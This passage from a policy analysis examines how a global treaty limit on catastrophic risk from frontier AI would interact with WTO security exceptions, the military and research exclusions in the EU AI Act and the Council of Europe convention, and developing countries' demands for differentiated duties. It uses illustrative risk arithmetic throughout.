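The United States has also tried to change the rule itself. In December 2025 it reminded WTO members of its long-held view that each country has a sovereign right and responsibility to protect its essential security interests. In March 2026 it asked members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, to adopt an authoritative interpretation that would let each state decide both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the three circumstances exists. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. This is the widest reading of "which it considers", and the Russian panel rejected it.

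The paper presents security judgments as inherently political and unsuited to a trade organisation. It also calls litigation "futile", because no government would or should withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. The American record partly supports this, since the United States kept its labelling rules for Hong Kong goods after losing the case. But the United States also made such rulings easier to ignore by disabling the Appellate Body. Even if states do disregard adverse rulings, that shows a problem with enforcement, not that states are entitled to be the only judges of their own claims.

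A better argument for deference is that a government may have intelligence it cannot show to a tribunal, and the judges won't bear the consequences if they are wrong. Russia's hypothetical question shows how awkward this can become. In the Hong Kong case, the United States argued that paragraph (a), the right to withhold information, would lose its force if a state had to prove its security claim. The WTO panel replied that a right to withhold information makes sense only if somebody may ask for it, but accepted that a state might cite paragraph (a) to explain a gap in its evidence. That seems fair for a trade dispute, where a panel can learn most of what it needs from public events. It would work less well for AI, because the evidence that a system is dangerous may consist of test results that the government regards as secret.

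Other WTO members have mostly favoured some review. When they adopted the Russian report in April 2019, the European Union said that a totally self-judging exception had no basis in the WTO agreements. Canada, Mexico and Turkey also welcomed the panel's approach, according to the minutes in Weiler and colleagues. Australia agreed that the panel had jurisdiction but stressed deference to the state concerned. China had already argued for review with "extreme caution". In the Saudi case, Bahrain sided with the United States.

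Members submitted several papers on WTO reform in early 2026. The United States quotes the EU and British papers to support its proposals on transparency and other matters, but not in its section on security. In its paper, the African Group strongly reaffirmed decision-making by consensus, which would let any member block the American interpretation. WTO rules formally allow a three-quarters majority to adopt an interpretation, but that would still require the votes of many governments that have defended review.

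In December 2024, under President Biden, the United States also asked for an interpretation that would put security judgments beyond review, but it said affected states could bring "non-violation" claims. In such a claim, a state argues that a measure has deprived it of benefits it was entitled to expect from a treaty, whether or not the measure breaks any rule. If it wins, the other state may keep the measure but should offer an adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods. The Biden administration said this allowed "rebalancing" without interfering in a state's assessment of its own security. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy, which the security section of the March 2026 paper does not mention.

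### One breach under three clauses

Suppose that states A, B and C join a treaty capping the risk from each state's frontier AI systems at 1 in 100,000 a year. If A and B comply, C's yearly exposure to risk from them is about 2 in 100,000. A then approves a more capable system, which raises the risk from its territory to 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, and C's exposure to about 11 in 100,000. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. A says it needs the system to repel cyberattacks, because B's armed forces are building something similar. C complains, and the outcome depends on the treaty's security clause.

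If the clause is fully self-judging, as in the American proposal, A's announcement ends the case. The tribunal notes that A has invoked the exception, and the system stays in operation. B can then do the same. If the risk from B's territory also reaches 1 in 10,000, C's exposure returns to 2 in 10,000, its level without a treaty.

The limit still constrains A a little. A has to admit that it is over the limit, and it remains bound wherever it is unwilling to make a security claim in public. The treaty could also require A to report each use of the exception. The WTO's services agreement already requires members to report their security measures, and the end of those measures, as fully as possible. But reporting duties are easy to neglect. In the same March 2026 paper, the United States complains that naming and shaming has failed to make members disclose their subsidies. By the responsible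 committee's last meeting of 2025, 113 members, more than two thirds of the total, had not filed that year's subsidy notification.

**A clause reviewable for good faith.** Suppose the treaty copies Article XXI and a tribunal follows the Russian panel. A must first show that one of the three circumstances exists. If A and B are close to war, it will succeed. If they are trading normally and only competing, it will probably fail to show an emergency and have to argue that the system supplies its armed forces. A will easily identify an essential security interest, since protecting the population from attack is the standard example.

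The tribunal would then ask whether the breach is plausibly connected to that interest. A restricted system that defends military networks would meet this test. If A also let the developer sell the system to the public, allowing those sales would be more like Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, a breach with no evident link to the emergency. The limit would still bind most commercial systems, and in peacetime it might bind some military ones.

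The limit would fail in a real crisis between A and B, when both have the strongest reasons to take risks. The tribunal could not ask whether a safer system would have been enough, because A decides what is necessary. It also would not weigh the danger to C, unless the negotiators added something like the check on third-party interests that the EU proposed. In the Russian case, outsiders mostly faced lost or delayed trade, but C would face a greater chance of catastrophe, which the limit was meant to prevent. A could also withhold its test results under a provision like paragraph (a), so C might never learn that the risk was 1 in 10,000.

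**A self-judging clause with compensation.** Under the third clause, A again decides alone whether security justifies the breach, but it must compensate C for the added risk, which is about 9 in 100,000 a year. If the catastrophe would kill a million of C's residents, the expected loss is 90 lives a year. At an assumed $5 million per life, A would owe C $450 million annually. Halving the excess risk would halve what A owes, so this clause gives A a reason to make the system safer, which neither of the others does. C could spend the money on vaccines or emergency stocks.

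But the clause lets A exceed the limit if it pays. If the system is worth $50 billion a year to A, A will pay and keep running it, and C's exposure will stay at 11 in 100,000. Compensation works better in trade, where a state that loses exports can gain other exports of similar value. C cannot recover from a catastrophe that way, and A might be unable to pay after one. The parties would also need someone to estimate the excess risk. Outsiders would therefore still judge how dangerous A's systems are, even though they would not judge its security needs, and A may find this equally intrusive.

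C would be unwise to rely on an ordinary non-violation claim. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* describes such claims as hard to win and questions whether the states hit by the steel tariffs could have shown that they had no reason to anticipate them. A could argue that C knew about the security exception when it joined the treaty and should have expected A to use it. To avoid that argument, negotiators would have to write into the treaty the duty to compensate and a method for calculating the amount.

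C also has security interests. The Russian panel defined these as the protection of territory and population from external threats, which fits C's complaint against A fairly well. If WTO members adopted the American interpretation, C could declare A's systems a threat to its essential security and shut out A's goods in breach of its trade obligations, and no panel could review that decision either. This might put little pressure on A if C's economy is small, but several states in C's position could act together.

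## Military and security AI left out of existing AI law

Under a security exception, the rule still applies, so a government that departs from it must invoke the exception to justify doing so. Even Russia had to do this before a WTO panel, though it told the panel very little. An exclusion removes the activity from the law at the start, so the government has nothing to justify, report or defend. Outsiders can still argue that an activity falls outside the exclusion, but only if they know the activity exists.

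The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both have exclusions for military and security AI, and anyone drafting a global risk limit would probably look to their wording.

### The EU AI Act

Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged. The same article protects member states' powers over national security "in any event", in line with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. European governments kept this power even though they have pooled their powers over trade and much else.

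The official explanation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Recital 24*, adds that security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. It also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military systems. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French-language commentary, similarly argues that lethal autonomous weapons need international rather than regional rules. This argument is fair for weapons but weaker for catastrophic risk, because no treaty yet limits how much of that risk a military AI programme may create.

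The exclusion was contentious. According to the French commentary, the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, strengthened the exclusion, and the final Act followed its position. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the governments were reacting to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that national security takes an activity outside EU law only if the government carries it out alone. If a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law still applies. Governments tried to reverse this in a 2021 draft law on electronic privacy, then put almost the same wording into the AI Act. According to Vogiatzoglou, the clause arguably conflicts with the court's case law, which ranks above the Act, so a later ruling could narrow it.

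That ruling matters a good deal for frontier AI because private companies build most of the systems. Under the court's approach, a company that trains a model for a defence ministry might have to follow the Act, even though the wording of Article 2 would exempt it.

The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market either, except for testing in real-world conditions. Another passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu justifies these exclusions by the freedom of science and the need to support innovation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), likewise excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release.

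These research exclusions make sense for most products, since a faulty CV-screening tool harms nobody until an employer uses it. But a frontier model could cause harm before release if someone stole it or its operators lost control of it during a test. A developer that keeps a very capable model in-house for research has a good argument that the Act does not apply.

Security systems excluded from AI law still have to comply with other laws. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data protection law applies if, for example, an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider collected. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights may apply too. These laws protect people from surveillance and abuse, but they would do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe in another country.

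### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. It describes its AI convention as the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no level of risk. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains three exclusions, all in Article 3:

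- **National security.** A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. It may still choose to apply it.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **National defence.** Matters relating to defence are outside the convention altogether, with no conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own founding statute.

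The convention's security exclusion is looser than the AI Act's, because an activity only has to be "related to" security. The convention has no court. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so in practice a state would mostly decide for itself what counts as security.

Babická and Giacomin's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel pressed to leave the private sector out of the convention as well. The compromise lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. The European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed solely for security and defence, to match the AI Act. An earlier draft expressly covered the design and development of AI systems, but the research exclusion now removes most of that coverage.

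Civil society groups objected to the security exclusion. In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations (CINGO) wanted the convention either not to mention national security, so that national courts would weigh it case by case, or to treat it as a ground for restricting rights. Any restriction would need to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Responding to the argument that the European Convention on Human Rights would apply despite the blanket exclusion, CINGO said that it does not bind countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, which were expected to join the AI convention.

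Under the convention, security activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. According to the draft explanatory report, any interference with human rights must have a legal basis and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. Defence activities also remain subject to international law. Once a system leaves the laboratory, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that come to light in research. This last duty might help state C, but state A judges what is appropriate.

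None of this binds anyone yet, because the convention is not in force. It will enter into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification by mid-October.

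The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. EU countries will probably not supply those three either, because the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, a proposal for the EU to conclude the convention, say that only the Union should become a party. That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed. Switzerland, one of the 15, does not plan to consult on the necessary legislation until spring 2027, according to Swiss OFCOM's *artificial intelligence* page. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

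Under the same recitals, the European Commission would not discuss national security AI, or take any position on it, at meetings of the parties. The subject would then be missing from much of the diplomacy as well as the law.

### One model with civil and military users

Many AI systems are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. Suppose a company in state A, which has a law like the AI Act, trains one model. The company uses it to build a chatbot for the public and sells a version of the model to the air force.

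If a company offers the same chatbot to an air force and a civilian customer, the EU AI Act covers the chatbot and the company must comply, because the chatbot's purpose is not exclusively military. The air force's own use remains excluded, even if it uses the ordinary chatbot unchanged to plan operations. A separate system that the company builds for the air force alone is also excluded. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, but under the legal text the exemption depends on how people sell and use a system, regardless of its design.

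A military system also falls within the Act if the air force lends its version to the police or a disaster-relief agency, even temporarily, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure that it complies. A police force would have trouble doing this for a frontier system that it did not build and whose test results are secret. The convention similarly covers dual-use systems as far as they are intended for purposes other than national security, according to its explanatory report, and it covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

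The boundary between police work and national security is unclear. The EU's Court of Justice treats threats to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a developer could apply this test when it puts a system on the market. A system that repels cyberattacks, like the one A wanted in the earlier example, could count as either police work or national security.

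The exclusion may be narrower in practice than on paper, because systems with both civilian and security uses fall under the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects that companies with both civilian and security customers would need to build separate systems, and that a system for security agencies alone might not be profitable. European defence policy is also moving towards shared technology. The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) calls for synergies between civil and defence innovation and for opening more start-up funding to dual-use technology. If this leads to more mixed systems, the Act should cover more of the technology that security agencies use. But a government with a large enough budget can pay for a separate system, and the governments most worried about a rival have the strongest reason to do so.

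The greater problem is that both laws classify AI mainly by purpose. This works for harms that depend on purpose, such as an unfair decision about a welfare claim, but catastrophic risk depends much more on what a model can do and how well its operators control it. If thieves stole the air force's model and used it to design a pathogen, the model's military purpose would not reduce the harm.

### How much risk an exclusion can leave

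Suppose that A and B agree to hold the civil systems on their territory to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each, the level that C would accept. The treaty excludes military programmes, and A runs one at 1 in 10,000. As before, the figures are illustrative. For risks this small, C can simply add them:

1 + 1 + 100 = 102 in 1,000,000.

The excluded programme accounts for 100 of the 102 chances in 1,000,000, or about 98% of the risk. C faces 102 times the risk it would accept, and has about a 1 in 200 chance of suffering a catastrophe over fifty years. Yet A and B comply fully with the treaty, and their published figures add up to only 2 in 1,000,000.

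If the civil systems had each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 without the treaty, C's exposure would have been about 300 in 1,000,000, so the treaty's limit removes roughly two-thirds of it. If A and B made their civil systems ten times safer again, the remaining risk would fall by less than 2%, whereas halving the risk from the military programme would cut it by 49%.

The 98% depends on the assumption that the military programme is a hundred times as dangerous as either state's civil systems. If it were ten times as dangerous, it would supply 83% of the total, and if it were equally dangerous, a third. Military systems might well be safer in some respects, since they have fewer users and are better guarded, but secrecy keeps outside experts from finding faults, and fear of a rival encourages haste. An exclusion could also make the military programme more dangerous relative to civil systems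 over time, because a strict limit on civil work alone gives A a reason to move its riskiest projects into the military programme, where they no longer count.

### Bringing the excluded risk back

**Narrower exclusions.** Negotiators could adopt the Court of Justice's approach and exclude only work that a government does with its own staff. The limit would then apply to private contractors, and so to much of today's frontier AI. But A could avoid the limit by moving the work into a state laboratory. CINGO's alternative, a test of necessity and proportionality, would be harder to avoid because it applies whoever does the work. But a court or another body would have to apply it, and because courts have mostly used such tests to protect people from their own governments, the drafters would have to state that the danger to C's residents also counts.

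A state could keep its military systems out of the civil treaty and accept a separate limit for them. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) proposes a European agreement on military AI that borrows the AI Act's framework for grading risks. Armed forces already work with risk limits. For example, the US Defense Department standard MIL-STD-882 defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite it in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, where they argue that military AI should meet established thresholds of this kind and that talk of an arms race with China is being used to lower them. They are not arguing for a global risk limit, because they are sceptical of "existential" risks from AI and think AI companies also invoke these to lower the thresholds.

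Their example weakens the claim that defence work cannot operate under a limit. But the US government applies that standard to itself, so under a similar rule A would still set the level and judge its own compliance. C would benefit only if A chose a strict level. If a military rule cut the programme's risk to 1 in 100,000, C's exposure would fall from 102 to 12 in 1,000,000.

A treaty could apply to any model above a certain level of capability, from training onwards, before anyone knows how it will be used and regardless of who ordered it. This would avoid most of the arguments about purpose, and it fits catastrophic risk best. The AI Act already does something similar for models on the market. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the dangers of release, including the danger that a model makes biological weapons easier to develop.

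The limit would need to define carefully which models it covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, seems to escape Article 55 despite the danger of misuse, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. A limit that applied from the start of training also could not include the research exclusions found in both the Act and the convention. State laboratories would be the hardest part. If the limit left them out, A could train its military model there, but if it covered them, A would have to let outsiders assess some of its most secret work.

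Negotiators could fix the tolerable level of risk by treaty but let each state judge whether its own military AI complies. For example, a treaty could cap all the risk from A's territory, civil and military together, at 1 in 100,000, but let A certify the military share without publishing its evidence. A could then no longer lawfully run a military programme with a risk of 1 in 10,000. C would have to rely on A's honesty, and A might well cheat. But if a leak later exposed the programme, C would have a legal claim against A for breaking the treaty, which it would not have if the treaty excluded military AI.

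## Development priorities and unequal duties

Military exclusions mostly help states that already have advanced AI. Poorer states object instead that a global risk limit could stop them from ever catching up. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for full respect for national sovereignty, development priorities and "policy space" (room for governments to choose their own policies).

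The argument is that the leading countries built their AI systems when no treaty capped the risk, exposing everyone to the danger while keeping most of the profits, chips, data and skilled staff. If they now agree on a limit, newcomers will have to meet a standard that the leaders never faced while they were growing, and with fewer engineers and less money. Waiting would also harm the leaders less. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, a system that can diagnose a sick child or teach a class might save many lives, and each year of delay would mean losing some of them. On this view, a single global limit would preserve the leaders' advantage, and poor countries would bear much of the burden.

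CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) summarises a joint statement by two civil-society networks from the Global South, which says that a handful of American and Chinese companies hold over 90% of AI data-centre capacity.

These critics do want some binding rules. The same two networks called for a worldwide moratorium on AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. The Group of 77 (2026) said in an earlier statement, in May, that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, but it also said that governance should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation and for developing countries to help set safety approaches. A government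 could hold all these views and still accept a common limit on catastrophic risk if it had a say in writing the limit and got something in return.

### Benefit divided by loss

A simple rule shows why a poorer country might choose a higher tolerable risk level. Suppose a government accepts a risk as long as the loss it expects each year is no bigger than the yearly benefit. Let p be the yearly probability of catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and B the yearly benefit. The government accepts the risk when p × L ≤ B, so the highest yearly risk worth accepting is

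p = B / L.

Both B and L can be measured in years of national welfare. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country the equivalent of 100 years of its welfare. If frontier AI raises yearly welfare by 1%, the highest acceptable risk is 0.01 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. A 4% gain justifies 4 in 10,000. (These figures are again illustrative.)

The poorer country may well have the 4% gain. A service worth $80 a year to each person adds 4% to an average income of $2,000 but only 1% to an average income of $8,000. Two governments that agree on the danger and hold the same values could still choose tolerable risk levels that differ by a factor of four. In that respect, this argument is stronger than the one from trade law, which relies on differences in values.

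The rule is easy to misuse, though. B should include only the extra benefit over the best safer alternative. If a country could get three of its four percentage points by adapting existing models, a new frontier system would add only one point and justify a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same as in the richer country. The 100-year figure is also a guess. If the catastrophe killed nearly everyone and future generations counted, the loss might be 1,000 years or more, and every acceptable risk would fall at least tenfold.

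A bigger flaw is that the rule leaves out losses to other countries. Suppose state D, a poor country with 2% of the world's welfare, wants to host a frontier developer, and a global catastrophe would deprive every country of 100 years of its own welfare. The world would then lose 50 times as much as D. If D alone benefits, counting the world's losses lowers the highest acceptable risk from 4 in 10,000 to 8 in 1,000,000.

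Rich countries make the same mistake. If state A has 25% of the world's welfare and gains 1% from its systems, counting everyone's losses lowers its acceptable risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. A's acceptable risk falls less than D's because A would bear a larger share of the loss. Once everyone's losses are counted, D has a weaker case for taking risks than A, although its case was stronger before.

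D's case would hold again if its systems raised welfare by 4% in every country, because the acceptable risk would then return to 4 in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to A and B, which have created the risk in the examples so far, and gives them a reason to share their systems if they want other countries to tolerate the danger. Even then, C could gain nothing while the average gain was large, and C still would not have consented.

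### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental negotiators have faced a similar conflict for decades. Their usual answer is common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that all states share a duty whose burden varies with their capacity and past contribution to the problem. The best-known version is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a non-binding text. In Principle 7, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure they put on the global environment and the technology and money they command. Principle 11 adds that some countries' environmental standards may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing countries.

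But Principle 2 of the declaration also makes every state responsible for ensuring that activities under its control do not damage the environment of other states, with no exception for poor states. By analogy, D has a good claim to receive help with the cost of safety, but a much weaker claim to be allowed to endanger C.

The United States never fully accepted the principle. In a written reservation in 1992, it rejected any reading of Principle 7 that gave it international obligations or gave developing countries lesser responsibilities, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. It would probably resist an AI treaty that used the same words.

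The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, puts the idea into practice. *Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), let a developing country delay compliance for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. It could not exceed that amount during the delay. For a later group of chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, developing countries had to cut their use to 90% of a baseline by 2015, 65% by 2020 and 32.5% by 2025, and must stop almost entirely from 2030.

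Richer countries also pay into a fund, created under Article 10, that covers agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. Article 5 states that those countries' compliance will depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. If the help is inadequate, a developing country can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply, and the other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the matter. This gives developing countries some leverage if donors fail to pay.

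The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change divides duties in another way. All parties share the goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, but each chooses its own contribution. Developed countries are supposed to lead and provide finance. As with a global risk limit, the parties agree on one level of danger for the whole planet and divide the work unequally. But nothing guarantees that the national contributions will add up to the goal. If states chose their own shares of AI risk, C could not count on the total staying below the limit.

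Some groups want to apply the principle to AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls it a "ground norm" for international AI governance, mainly to redress economic exploitation by the digital industry. The two reasons in Principle 7 also fit catastrophic risk well, because the countries that lead in frontier AI have created most of the danger so far and have the most money and expertise to reduce it.

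### What can differ for frontier AI

Most burdens of a global risk limit can vary between countries. A state with no frontier developers could have ten years to set up a licensing office and train inspectors. This delay would add no risk as long as the full rules applied before anyone began training a frontier system there. Such a state could also file a one-page declaration each year, while A and B reported in detail on every large training run. A and B could pay for D's safety tests and for some of the electricity and computing capacity D needs to use AI at all. They could also guarantee D access to systems that have passed the tests.

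The treaty would have to specify which states get lighter duties, and neither income nor bloc membership would be a good guide. China belongs to the developing world in many UN settings, but it also hosts some of the most capable AI developers. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Johanna Costigan notes that China's claim to be a developing country is under growing strain. The Montreal Protocol's grace period depended partly on a country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly assign duties by the amount of frontier computing on a state's territory.

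The level of risk is different because everyone is exposed to it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for each state, A and B comply, and D gets an exemption that lets it run systems at 40 in 100,000. C's yearly exposure is then 42 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000, and 95% of it comes from D. Over a ten-year exemption, the chance that D's systems cause a global catastrophe is about 1 in 250. The Montreal Protocol could allow a grace period because developing countries used little of the chemicals at first and the treaty capped their use. But even a poor country can create as much risk as A if it hosts a frontier system.

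The exemption would also let a developer in A that found the limit too strict build its next data centre in D and move the risk there. Under Principle 14 of the Rio Declaration, states should discourage the relocation of seriously harmful activities to other states.

A court has considered a similar problem in seabed mining. Nauru, a small Pacific state, sponsored a company that wanted to explore the international seabed, and in 2010 it asked for an advisory opinion on the extent of a sponsoring state's liability for damage. According to the American Society of International Law, Nauru argued that developing countries would in effect be shut out if they could not limit their liability. In February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered that rich and poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities and liability, because companies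 from rich countries might otherwise set up in poor ones to escape strict rules. But it accepted that the precaution expected of a state could vary with its capabilities. Allowing the same variation for frontier AI would be risky, since a state with few capable regulators could then lawfully take less care over an equally dangerous system.

National levels could differ safely only if they were shares of a fixed worldwide total. Suppose the total is 4 in 100,000 a year, with 1 in 100,000 each for A and B and the remaining 2 in 100,000 reserved for newcomers. D could then have twice A's allowance, and C would never face more than the agreed total. D could also lease part of its unused share to A in exchange for money or computing time. This arrangement would answer the complaint that the leaders had used up the allowance before anyone else arrived. But D's share would be only a twentieth of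 the 4 in 10,000 it might choose for itself. Risk estimates are also probably too imprecise to divide such small amounts fairly.

### Access as part of the bargain

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper published in Geneva in July 2026 for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) tries to combine a common limit on danger with help for poorer countries. He divides AI governance into three layers. The first is a narrow set of binding rules on loss of control over frontier systems and on the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The second is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents. The third covers everything else, including content rules and industrial policy, and stays with national governments.

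The binding rules would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The lower figure is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold, because developers need less computation over time to reach a given capability. Stauffacher bases the proposal on the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed then on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other regulation to each country.

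Stauffacher argues that no country's development suffers much from a rule against outcomes that would endanger everyone's development. That is true for most countries, which have no prospect of training a frontier system soon. The argument is less convincing for D, which may have to delay or give up a profitable project. The proposal also leaves open the main question of how much risk the covered systems may carry. Its threshold only determines which systems the rules cover, so negotiators would still have to agree on a level of risk.

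The paper is most useful on what poorer states should get in return for accepting binding rules. It predicts that most nations will reject such rules if the leading states seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". It therefore proposes helping countries adapt open models to their own languages, health systems and farms, which it expects to deliver most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost of training a new model. It also proposes regional computing centres shared by several countries, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

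If the paper is right about adaptation, D needs much less risk under the benefit-to-loss rule than it first appeared to. But a developer cannot recall an open model once others have downloaded it, so open access would have to exclude models dangerous enough to fall under the binding rules. D could use those models through the developer's servers, but it would then depend on the developer and its government.

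Stauffacher takes the bargain from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and Article IV promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher warns that many in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept this promise. Article IV sets no sums or deadlines, so a breach is hard to prove. Stauffacher wants access under an AI treaty to be "real, funded, and early".

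The timing of support matters more for AI than it did for ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, a poor country could fall behind on its duties if the money failed to arrive, and the extra damage would be small. An AI treaty could not safely let D exceed the risk limit whenever A was late with a payment. D would therefore lack the leverage that poor countries had under the Montreal Protocol, so it would be wise to insist on receiving much of the money and computing capacity before it accepts the limit. The treaty could also let D suspend its own payments or minor reporting duties if A defaulted, since doing so would not raise the risk to C.

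### American and Chinese offers

The two leading AI powers both promise poorer countries access and sovereignty, but they mean different things by sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, thinks most countries should stop trying to build their own AI industries. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he criticises UN-backed plans for every country to have its own computers, data and models. He expects these plans to produce many small copies of last year's technology. He recommends "innovation sovereignty", the power to create things that do not yet exist. Countries would specialise and trade with trusted partners through Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition.

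Helberg may be right that forty national models would waste a lot of money. But he defines sovereignty as the ability to invent, whereas the objection to a global risk limit concerns the legal authority to decide. Under his plan, D might contribute usefully to an American supply chain and still have no say in how much risk American developers take. His colleague Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, dismissed AI governance through the UN or China's new AI organisation as a "myth", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

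Access through trusted partners can also end suddenly. On 12 June, eleven days before Helberg's essay appeared, the US government moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds, and the company suspended access worldwide. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) recounts this from a Reuters report. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the episode illustrates why D might want some computing capacity of its own.

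"Equal AI sovereignty" is that newspaper's phrase. The official text, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), refers to "digital sovereignty" and says every country has the right to choose its own AI path and suppliers. It also calls for global standards for testing large AI models and assessing their risk levels, which Tao and Sun describe more narrowly as cybersecurity risk levels. China would thus share some of the work of judging risk, but the paper proposes no common level of tolerable risk and opposes any country imposing rules on others.

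China has also set up an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. WAICO's priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work. It promises to respect national sovereignty and promote safe AI.

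The help on offer is modest so far. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) warned against "new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year in total. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, sees WAICO as a way to draw the Global South towards Chinese AI technology, though she finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts. D could use the competition between the two powers to get better terms, perhaps by offering to sign a risk limit in return for computing capacity, but neither power's offer currently includes such a limit.

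## Distrust of rivals and resistance to inspection

A government may accept a global risk limit in principle and be able to afford it, but still reject it because it does not trust the other parties. It may fear that a rival will sign the treaty, keep building in secret and take the lead. It may also fear that inspectors will learn how its developers work, where its data centres are vulnerable and what its armed forces do with AI. Governments often raise these fears together, although addressing the first worsens the second, because more inspection makes it harder for a rival to cheat but also exposes more of the government's own secrets.

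### When restraint pays

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to keep to the limit or race past it, and A scores the possible outcomes as follows. The scores are illustrative, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

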